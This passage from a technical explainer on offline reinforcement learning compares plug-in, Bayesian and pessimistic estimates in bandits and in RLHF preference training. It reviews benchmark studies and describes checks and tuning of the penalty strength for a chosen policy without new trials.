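The posterior mean, however, can differ greatly from the raw average when an arm has few pulls. Suppose the prior treats every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, separately for each arm. An arm with one successful pull then has a posterior mean of 2/3, and an arm with one failed pull has a posterior mean of 1/3. The first arm has 10,000 pulls, so its posterior mean is almost equal to its raw average. The comparison is 0.99 against 0.67 in the original problem and 0.01 against 0.67 in the swapped problem, so the Bayesian plug-in rule picks a good arm both times.

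Choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean also avoids the optimizer's curse if the prior is right, because the chosen arm's posterior mean remains an unbiased forecast after the choice. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian estimates for this reason in their 2006 article. Unlike subtracting a penalty, shrinking an estimate towards the prior can also raise a low estimate. An arm with no records has a posterior mean of 1/2 in this example, so the rule ranks it above any arm whose posterior mean is below 1/2.

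How well this rule does depends on the prior. If the first arm had a mean reward of 0.6 and the others 0.01, the same rule would choose an arm with a lucky pull and lose 0.59. Only about ten of the 999 single pulls would have given a reward, which strongly suggests that the lucky arms are poor. The rule could use this evidence if its prior treated the arms as similar, but not if it treated each arm separately.

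Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, develops this kind of prior for problems such as choosing what to recommend from a large catalogue. The method fits a reward model in which the parameters of different actions share a hidden structure, so a record of one action gives information about others. Aouali proves that the average loss under the prior shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, even if the logged policy never took some actions. The advantage over standard reward models grows with the number of actions. Aouali does not reject pessimism in general, since the thesis also develops pessimistic bounds for estimates that reweight the records.

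Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) make a stronger case against penalties in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, where they argue that LCB rules are inherently flawed for limiting Bayesian regret. However, they measure regret as the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that, under the posterior, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, not as the average loss.

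Their example has one arm known to be worth exactly 0. The others have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and mean $\beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations that the LCB rule subtracts. Every arm then has a penalised value of 0, and if the tie goes to the known arm, the LCB rule chooses it even though the others have a higher mean. FlatOPO, a published LCB method, sets $\beta$ to about 10.7 when there are ten arms and $\delta = 0.1$. By Petrik and colleagues' bounds, FlatOPO's regret in this example is at least $12.7\sigma$, while the plug-in rule's is at most $4.3\sigma$.

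With that value of $\beta$, the rejected arms are 10.7 standard deviations better than the chosen one, so almost any sensible rule would prefer them. The example is therefore a much better argument against excessive penalties than against small ones. In the simulations of Petrik and colleagues, however, the plug-in rule beat FlatOPO throughout, and they found no value of $\beta$ for which FlatOPO did better. But these tests used synthetic problems with known normal priors, so the plug-in rule had the correct prior, which an analyst with real records does not have.

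Neither rule did best in these simulations. Petrik and colleagues' own method minimises an upper bound on the regret and often randomises between arms. Randomising cannot reduce the average loss below that of the best single arm, but it can reduce the chance of a very large loss. They also note that an LCB rule suits a different aim, maximising the reward itself at a given level of confidence. A hospital that must avoid a bad outcome may want such a floor on the reward, while a website making thousands of small, unrelated choices has more reason to care about the average.

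### Language models trained on fixed preference data

The same choice between plug-in and pessimistic estimates arises in training language models on human preferences. The state is a prompt and the action is a whole response, so the problem is a bandit with an enormous number of arms. People seldom give responses a numerical score. They compare two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The usual statistical model, the *Bradley–Terry* model, assumes that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

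$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

A program fits a reward function $r$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. It then trains the language model to produce responses with high estimated reward.

A lucky record is as dangerous here as in the slot machine example. Suppose a poor response appears in only one comparison, and its true reward is 2 lower than its rival's. It still wins with probability 0.12. If it wins, raising its estimated reward always makes the recorded preference more probable, so without information from similar responses, the fit raises that estimate to the top of the permitted range.

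Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that such failures can persist however large the dataset is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The maximum-likelihood weights then converge to the true ones only in the directions that the comparisons cover, but a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward may depend on other directions. With four actions and a suitable way of sampling comparisons, this policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons $n > 1$. In the same problem, a pessimistic version evaluates each policy under the least favourable weights that fit the data, and its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

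The pessimistic version must account for comparisons revealing only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so the data never determine the overall level. If the penalty included uncertainty about that level, it could be huge even for two responses that people had compared thousands of times. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference feature vector before computing the uncertainty, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

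#### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Zhu and colleagues measure the loss in reward alone. In practice, developers usually also penalise the new model for differing from a reference model $\pi_0$, typically the version before preference training. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler term is the average of $\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ over the responses of the new model. A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. The best policy for a given reward function has the form

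$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta\, r(a)},$$

so it multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with the reward. "Greedy" choice in this literature means using the plug-in estimate of $r$ in this formula, with no penalty for uncertainty.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any response is within a factor of $e^\eta$ of the reference model's. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this limit. When the data cover the reference model's responses, they also cover every policy that could be optimal for some reward function, with a coverage ratio at most $e^\eta$ times larger. The policies that make the supremum term large are no longer candidates. Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage because it involves only the reference model, but together with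 the limit on the ratio it has the effect of all-policy coverage.

The 1,000-arm bandit shows how much this can help when the reference policy is the recorded shares of the arms and $\eta = 10$. In the original problem, about ten bad arms have an average of 1, but together they start with less than 0.1% of the probability. Their factor of $e^{10}$ is only slightly larger than the good arm's $e^{9.9}$, so the greedy policy still plays the good arm 99.9% of the time. In the swapped problem, the 999 good arms start with 9% of the probability. Nearly all of them have an average of 1, which gives them a factor of $e^{10}$, while the first arm's factor is only $e^{0.1}$. The greedy policy therefore plays a good arm more than 99.9% of the time.

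As $\eta$ grows, the penalty weakens and so does its protection. In the original problem, the lucky bad arms together become as probable as the good one at $\eta \approx 690$. At $\eta = 1{,}000$ they have about 96% of the probability, and the plug-in failure returns. Too strong a penalty also reduces reward. At $\eta = 1$ in the swapped problem, the greedy policy plays a good arm only about 21% of the time. It is nearly optimal for the penalised objective but earns 0.22 where 0.99 is available.

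#### Greedy and pessimistic rates

To bring the loss in the penalised objective below $\varepsilon$ under the Bradley–Terry model, greedy choice needs at most

$$\frac{6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C_0\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, as Wu and colleagues proved. Here $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $C_0$ measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference model. The dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ is better than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ usual without a KL penalty, and an earlier pessimistic method had achieved the same. Greedy choice is also cheaper, because it does not need to compute a confidence bound for each response.

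The exponential factor can be far more costly than that saving. It is about 20 at $\eta = 1$, about 60,000 at $\eta = 5$ and more than a billion at $\eta = 10$. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, list the greedy rate with a milder factor, as

$$\frac{\eta\,e^{\eta}\log N_{\mathcal R}}{n},$$

which is still about 22,000 times larger at $\eta = 10$ than it would be without the exponential.

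Ji and colleagues then analyse a pessimistic method for bandits with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, where the records contain numerical rewards and come from the reference policy. The method subtracts a Hoeffding-type margin from each average and puts the result into the exponential formula. Write $C$ for the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. Apart from logarithms, the loss is at most

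$$\frac{\eta\,SAC}{n} \quad\text{if } \eta^2 \lesssim \frac{n}{SAC}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}} \quad\text{otherwise}.$$

They also prove matching lower bounds, so no method can do substantially better over the set of problems with a given $C$. With one prompt, ten responses, $C = 10$ and 10,000 records, the bound is $0.01\,\eta$ up to $\eta = 10$, then stays at 0.1 however weak the KL penalty becomes, as in an ordinary bandit. The greedy bound keeps growing exponentially and gives no guarantee at $\eta = 10$ with this much data.

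These figures overstate the advantage of pessimism. The factor $C$ can be as large as $e^\eta$ when the best response is very rare under the reference model. Pessimism then needs exponentially many records too, until the bound for weak penalties applies. It helps most when $C$ is much smaller than $e^\eta$ because the best policy stays closer to the reference than the formula would allow. The exponential in the greedy rate is also only an upper bound. Greedy choice did well on both versions of the 1,000-arm bandit at $\eta = 10$, where the exponential makes its guarantee useless. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, greedy choice had only slightly higher total loss than the optimistic methods, but these experiments tested online learning with six actions and $\eta = 1$, so they don't settle whether the penalty is worth having offline.

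Adding a penalty for uncertainty helps little when the KL penalty is strong. Zhu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that keeping a model close to its original version works as a form of pessimism. When the KL penalty is weak, the policy can move far from the data, and only the pessimistic method has a useful guarantee.

#### When only the top response matters

Some systems use the fitted reward model to rank several responses and return the best, so the exact probabilities of the others don't matter. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) measures the loss of only the top-ranked response, without a KL penalty in the score. After $n$ comparisons, the expected loss is at most a constant times $e^{-cn}$ for some $c > 0$, so a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough to reduce it to $\varepsilon$.

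Kang's result and the one by Zhu and colleagues both concern the response with the highest plug-in reward, but they reach different conclusions because their assumptions differ. Kang assumes that the comparisons come from the reference model, that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that under every candidate the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Zhu and colleagues can choose a way of sampling comparisons that makes the plug-in rule fail.

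Kang's guarantee also describes what happens as data accumulate for a fixed class of problems. The proof shows that the constants behind $c$ are positive but doesn't give their size, and $c$ can be tiny if the reference model rarely produces the responses that matter. Suppose the best response to a prompt has probability one in a million under the reference model. In 100,000 comparisons of two responses each, all for that prompt, the best response has about an 18% chance of appearing at all. Unless the reward model can judge that response from similar ones, the exponential improvement will not have started after 100,000 comparisons.

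## Testing the chosen policy and tuning the penalty

An experimenter with a simulator can run the chosen policy as often as necessary to measure its true value, but someone with only a fixed dataset has to judge the policy without running it. Most of the evidence on how the plug-in method behaves in practice comes from simulators, but some of it suggests checks that need no new data.

### Two experiments on the grid

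Buckman and colleagues compared four methods on their 8-by-8 grid: the plug-in method, a penalty based on counts, a proximal penalty, and plain imitation, which makes each move as often as it appears in the data. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

The behaviour policy made the optimal move except on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, when it picked one of the four moves at random. In one experiment, the dataset had 2,000 transitions and $\varepsilon$ ranged from 1, which is purely random behaviour, down to 0. If the visits spread evenly, each square has about 31 records, which gives the following coverage of the moves that are not optimal:

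| $\varepsilon$ | Expected records of each such move | Chance that a move has no record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

The plug-in method did well on random data and badly on data from a nearly optimal policy, which has no record of most alternative moves. Imitation did the reverse. The count-based penalty did best overall, and the proximal method's results followed the same pattern as imitation's but were better.

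In the other experiment, $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.5 and the dataset grew from one transition to 200,000. At the largest size, each alternative move has about 390 records. The plug-in method and the count-based penalty both approached the optimal policy, but the proximal method levelled off below it because its penalty does not shrink as data accumulate.

These results agree with the theory's predictions about coverage. They are weaker evidence about the size of the worst-case loss, because even a policy chosen blindly is worth about 75 out of 100 on this grid.

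The count-based penalty was also much weaker than the guarantee requires, because Buckman and colleagues folded its constants into $\alpha$, as they did for the proximal penalty. If this left a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ per step, its strength was about 0.005 on the theorem's scale, since the Hoeffding formula with $\delta = 0.05$ gives about $215/\sqrt n$. At that strength, the bound still contains 99.5% of the supremum term. The penalty's success on the grid therefore comes from slack in the bound, not from the guarantee.

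### Four small video games

Buckman and colleagues ran their neural network experiments on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They trained a DQN agent until it played nearly optimally, mixed its moves with random ones, and recorded 500,000 transitions for each mixture. They tested only a proximal penalty, because they knew of no usable uncertainty measure for neural networks.

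Much as on the grid, the plug-in method did well on exploratory data and poorly on near-optimal data, while the penalised method copied good behaviour and improved somewhat on mixed behaviour. The exception was Freeway, where, with data from a partly random policy, the plug-in method was nearly optimal and the penalised method barely beat imitation.

This failure fits the theory, since a proximal penalty can keep a policy from taking actions that the data cover well. The penalty strength of 0.25 may also have been a poor choice for Freeway, since Buckman and colleagues tuned it on Breakout. Three trials per setting are too few to tell which explanation is right.

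### Training on a frozen buffer

Two years earlier, Fujimoto and colleagues had found the same kind of failure in a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They trained DDPG, a deep Q-learning method for continuous actions, on three datasets of a million steps each:

- In the *imitation* dataset, a trained expert supplied all the data.
- In the *final buffer* dataset, another agent had learned from scratch with a great deal of random noise added to its actions, and the dataset held everything it experienced.
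- In the *concurrent* dataset, two agents learned from the same growing buffer, but only one of them chose the actions that filled it.

On all three, the agent that could not act did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues called the cause *extrapolation error*, meaning unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data.

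The imitation result is consistent with poor coverage. The agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, because the network overestimated them. The concurrent result is also consistent with poor coverage, even though both agents had identical data and used the same algorithm. When the acting agent overestimated an action, it tried that action and the outcome entered the buffer. The passive agent overestimated different actions, which neither agent tried.

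The result on the final buffer is harder to explain by coverage alone, because Fujimoto and colleagues designed that buffer to be diverse. A million noisy steps may still miss much of a continuous action space, but a network can also fit poorly where data exist. Fujimoto and colleagues also list training mismatch as a cause. The network fits most closely the state-action pairs that are common in the data, and the new policy may visit other pairs.

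### Large and varied datasets

In 2019, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi got much better results with unpenalised methods on Atari games. Their dataset was the entire training history of a DQN agent, 50 million steps from its first random moves to its play at the end of training. Standard algorithms trained on this history performed about as well as an agent that learned online.

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, then tried Atari data from a single policy. A partly trained DQN agent collected 10 million transitions, moving at random on 20% of steps in most episodes and almost never in the rest. Most of the algorithms did worse than the agent that collected the data. The exception was a new version of BCQ, which ignores actions that are rare in the data. It matched or beat the agent even when the agent's random moves were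 removed.

The two datasets differ more than their sizes suggest. With 20% random moves, ten random moves in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, so the single-policy dataset contains roughly one such run. It shows what follows an isolated deviation, but has almost no data on what happens when a policy behaves differently for long. The agent's full history contains data from many policies, each followed for a long time. Agarwal and colleagues' good results therefore fit the prediction that the plug-in method works when the data cover many policies.

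Yarats and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022, finding that unmodified online algorithms could match or beat specialised offline ones on data from agents that explored without pursuing a particular task. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) also notes evidence that sufficiently diverse data may reduce the need for pessimism. But coverage doesn't explain everything. Buckman and colleagues point out that some unpenalised methods in Agarwal and colleagues' study still collapsed on large, diverse datasets, and they attribute the collapses to instabilities in the networks.

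### Errors from the network and errors from the data

On the grid, the only error is *statistical*, meaning it comes from limited data. A neural network adds *function approximation* error, because it may be unable to represent the right values or training may fail to find them.

Buckman and colleagues saw many signs of unstable training in the games. A policy's performance swung widely from one update of the value targets to the next, and often started high and later fell sharply. To avoid divergence, they needed about 250,000 training steps between updates, whereas typical published work used fewer than 10,000. They also had to restart the network from new random weights each time. A better penalty for missing data would not fix any of these problems.

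A clearer separation of the two kinds of error comes from NEUBAY, the method in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. It learns a model of the environment and trains on imagined runs. For a run of $H$ steps, the training target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_j + \gamma^H \hat Q_H,$$

where the $\hat r_j$ are the model's rewards and $\hat Q_H$ is the network's own estimate of everything afterwards. Any overestimate in $\hat Q_H$ counts with weight $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight is 0.95 for a run of 5 steps and less than 0.01 for a run of 500.

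The experimenters shortened the imagined runs and kept the dataset and every other setting the same. On 12 simulated walking and running tasks, the average score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. The estimated values rose far above what the policies earned. Since the dataset was the same, the extra overestimation came from how the method used its own estimates.

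Poor uncertainty estimates can also cause trouble. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) reports that ensemble-based penalties had failed in practice because the ensemble's estimates were not good enough, particularly early in training. Its method starts by pulling the policy strongly towards the recorded actions, which lets the networks fit the data, and then gradually removes this pull until only the uncertainty penalty remains.

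An analyst can partly tell the two kinds of error apart without a simulator. If the one-step errors on held-out records are large even where data are plentiful, the cause is the network or its training. If training repeatedly on the same records from different random starting weights gives very different policies, the training is unstable. Neither test can detect a record whose outcome was good by chance.

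### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Jackson and colleagues tested ten older methods on nine datasets, with the same limited number of trial runs for each. ReBRAC and IQL did best, though neither came first on every dataset. ReBRAC refines TD3+BC by using separate penalties for the policy and the value estimates, and IQL avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions. On tasks other than walking and running, three methods that plan in a learned model, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth and did not beat imitation.

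MOPO and MOReL belong to the uncertainty-aware family, which Buckman and colleagues had expected to perform best. Jackson and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to settings that earlier researchers had fitted to walking and running tasks. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these implementations than against the uncertainty-aware approach itself.

In September 2026, Omi, Bae and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets and tuned every algorithm extensively. No algorithm dominated. ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, did best overall on continuous control tasks. On Atari games, simple imitation of the better-scoring episodes did best, and imitation of all episodes came second. CQL, which lowers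 the estimated values of unrecorded actions, came last on continuous control but third on Atari.

The success of imitation on Atari is consistent with the theory for near-expert data. The Atari datasets had only 100,000 states per game, 500 times fewer than the history Agarwal and colleagues used. However, all ten algorithms either imitate the data or restrain their value estimates, so the comparison does not measure how badly an unpenalised method would do.

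Smaller comparisons can easily be misleading. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 from 57 continuous control datasets, and about 25% of the subsets had a different winner from the full set. With subsets of 20, about 15% still did. A method's lead on Jackson and colleagues' nine datasets or Buckman and colleagues' four games is therefore weak evidence that it would lead elsewhere.

### Methods that drop the penalty

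NEUBAY has no explicit penalty and still competes with the leading penalised methods on some benchmarks. Its average of 80.1 on the 12 walking and running tasks compares with 83.6 for the best penalised method. It did much worse on a set of maze tasks, where it scored 28.8 against 64.9. Across 33 datasets, its results depended strongly on coverage:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
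|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The experimenters also added an uncertainty penalty of strength $\lambda$ to NEUBAY and kept everything else the same. The average scores were:

| Benchmark | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
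| Walking and running, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand, D4RL (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes, D4RL (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours $\lambda = 0$ because the other hyperparameters had been tuned without a penalty. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On one narrow Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

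Unlike the plug-in method, NEUBAY trains its policy across 100 learned models instead of one, and it ends an imagined run when the models' predictions differ too much. Its policy also chooses actions based on what has happened so far, so it can adapt. In a bandit with one known arm and one untried arm, such a policy tries the unknown arm briefly and returns to the known one if the results are bad. This recovers part of the correction that online learning provides, but only if there is a chance to recover from early mistakes, which a doctor treating one patient may not have.

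Some researchers object that penalties prevent a policy from coping with new situations. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that pessimism keeps a method from using everything its learned model can predict. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue instead that how the penalty varies between situations matters, and its size does not.

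The test uses a robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. A network learned penalised values for four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and then had to control the arm from other positions. When the penalties were the same in all four positions, the arm performed almost optimally, even with penalties ten times the highest possible return. When the penalties differed between positions in a way the task did not justify, performance fell as they grew.

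Weltevrede and colleagues assume that the penalised values already rank the right action first in the training positions, so their result does not remove the need to correct overestimates. It does reveal a weakness of count-based penalties. Two equivalent situations may have very different counts by chance and so receive different penalties.

### Three checks on the chosen policy

The analyst should first check how many records there are for the actions the chosen policy takes. To do this, the analyst can simulate the policy in the empirical model and note the first time $T$ at which it takes an action with fewer than, say, 20 records. The average of $\gamma^T$, counting zero for runs where this never happens, shows how much of the estimated value depends on poorly recorded actions. The same average for the behaviour policy gives a baseline.

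The share of time spent on such actions can be misleading. In the earlier example with three states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy that starts with the untried action spends only 10% of its discounted time on it. But $T = 0$, so $\gamma^T = 1$, and the entire estimate depends on where that action leads.

When states are too detailed for counts to be useful, the analyst can use a rule from the Atari version of BCQ. The analyst trains a network to estimate how likely each action is in each state, then flags every state where the policy's action is much less likely than the most likely one.

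The next check compares the predicted value with an estimate from held-out records. The analyst sets aside whole trajectories before training, so that no patient appears in both parts. Write $R_i$ for the total reward of held-out trajectory $i$. A standard estimate of the chosen policy's value gives more weight to trajectories that resemble what the policy would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\hat\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

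If the plug-in estimate is far above the estimate from records not used to choose the policy, the method probably chose that policy because random errors made its value look high. The gap between the two estimates measures this effect, called the optimizer's curse.

The held-out estimate may be very noisy. Suppose the Michigan hospital set aside a fifth of its 36,570 stays, every stay lasted eight days, and doctors were equally likely to give or withhold the diuretic each day. A policy that never randomises would match all eight of the doctors' decisions in a stay with probability $0.5^8 = 1/256$, so only about 29 of the 7,314 held-out stays would contribute to the estimate. With 90% survival and rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the standard error would be about 11 points, or more than 5 percentage points of survival.

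Held-out data also cannot test an action that does not appear in it. In the 1,000-arm bandit, if the method chose a lucky arm because of its single pull, that pull was in the training data, so the held-out data has no pulls of that arm. The analyst should treat this as a failed check. The comparison also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If doctors gave the drug to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody wrote down, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

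Two simpler comparisons can expose a faulty estimate. First, an estimate above the highest possible value must be wrong. Second, the analyst can test the evaluation method on the behaviour policy, whose value is roughly known from the average reward in the records. A method that misestimates this value is unlikely to be accurate for a new policy.

The last check is to choose the policy again with a range of penalty strengths, including zero, and see in which states it changes. In those states, the decision depends on the analyst's attitude to uncertainty. If there are only a few, the hospital could leave those decisions to doctors or collect more data about them.

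A choice that stays the same over a range of $\alpha$ can still be wrong. Suppose the first arm of the 1,000-arm bandit gives a reward with probability 0.6 instead of 0.99. With margins capped at 1, a lucky bad arm has a penalised value of $1-\alpha$ and the first arm has about $0.6 - 0.023\alpha$, so the method picks a bad arm for every $\alpha$ up to about 0.41. An analyst who tried only values of $\alpha$ up to 0.4 would see no change, but the first check would show that the chosen arm has only one record.

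### Why trial runs cannot set the penalty

Buckman and colleagues reject choosing $\alpha$ by running a policy trained at each strength and keeping the best, because these runs gather new information from the environment, which the offline problem rules out. They did not fully follow this rule in their own experiments, where they chose the penalty strengths by a small manual search.

Researchers commonly tune a method's settings by running its policies in the true environment. NEUBAY's two adjustable settings were tuned this way separately for each dataset, as were those of the methods it competed with. The resulting scores show how well a method performs once good settings have been found. A hospital with only its records can't tune this way, so it can't expect to do as well.

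In the comparison by Omi and colleagues, the strength of the policy penalty affected ReBRAC's scores in continuous control more than any other setting did. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight values for this penalty, from 0.0005 to 1, and seven for the penalty on value estimates, which makes 56 combinations.

The 56 policies could not all be tested on patients. Distinguishing 10% mortality from 8% with conventional statistical reliability takes about 3,200 patients per policy, so testing them all would take about 180,000 patients, five times the number of stays in the Michigan dataset. It would also expose many of those patients to poor policies.

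If a few trial runs are possible, the analyst should fix their number in advance and count them as part of the method. Jackson and colleagues simulate this with a bandit in which each arm is one of eight trained policies and each pull is one episode. On a Hopper task, some ReBRAC policies had mediocre averages but occasionally scored higher than the best policies ever did. As the bandit tried each policy once, these lucky results made it more likely to rate one of the "distractor" policies highest.

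Settings can also come from other tasks. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of training runs in each of several environments and used the median value of each setting as the default. On 25 environments not used to choose these defaults, the average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70. Tuning fully on each environment reached 0.93, so the borrowed settings achieved half of the gain from full tuning. A hospital could tune $\alpha$ on simulated patients in the same way, although the result would depend on how closely they resembled its real patients.

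### Choosing among candidates by estimated value

Another approach is to train a policy for each $\alpha$, estimate each policy's value from the data and choose the policy with the highest estimate. This uses *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected, in place of trial runs. But choosing the highest estimate applies the plug-in rule again, and *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) distinguishes choosing among many policies from evaluating one given policy.

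Comparing the candidates' estimated values cannot help choose $\alpha$ if the estimates come from the same empirical model used for training. The policy trained with $\alpha = 0$ has the highest value in that model by definition, so it always ranks first. Ranking the candidates by a penalised estimate has the same flaw, because the policy trained with that same penalty then ranks first.

Independent held-out data remove this circularity. The general bound for choices made from estimates still applies, but its supremum is now over the candidates, which are far fewer than the policies. If ten candidates were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 11 points, the candidate with the highest estimate would look about 17 points better than it is, on average. Similar candidates have correlated errors, which reduces this figure.

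The errors also vary in size, as they did in the 1,000-arm bandit. Suppose a strongly penalised policy matches the doctors' action 95% of the time. It would match about 66% of the held-out eight-day stays, or 4,850 of 7,314, and its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.9. The weakly penalised policy that matches 29 stays has a standard error of 11. If the analyst picks the highest estimate, the policy with the least data is the most likely to be chosen by luck.

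The remedy is again to compare lower confidence bounds. Suppose doctors achieve an average reward of 80, and the estimates are 95 for the weakly penalised policy and 83 for the strongly penalised one. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate leaves about 73 and 81, so the analyst would choose the strongly penalised policy. If no candidate's lower bound exceeded 80, the analyst would keep the doctors' policy. With more candidates, the analyst must subtract a wider margin from each estimate. An unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's value requires a third set of records not used for training or selection.

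Choosing a policy offline can work reasonably well in practice. Omi and colleagues report that in 2020, Paine and colleagues trained 2,560 policies on ten continuous control tasks and found that *fitted Q evaluation*, which repeatedly fits a value function to one fixed policy, could often rank them without new trials. A ranking can be right even when all the values are too high, provided the errors are similar across candidates. But the study covered only imitation and two methods that estimate values, and fitted Q evaluation extrapolates to unrecorded actions, as the original training did.
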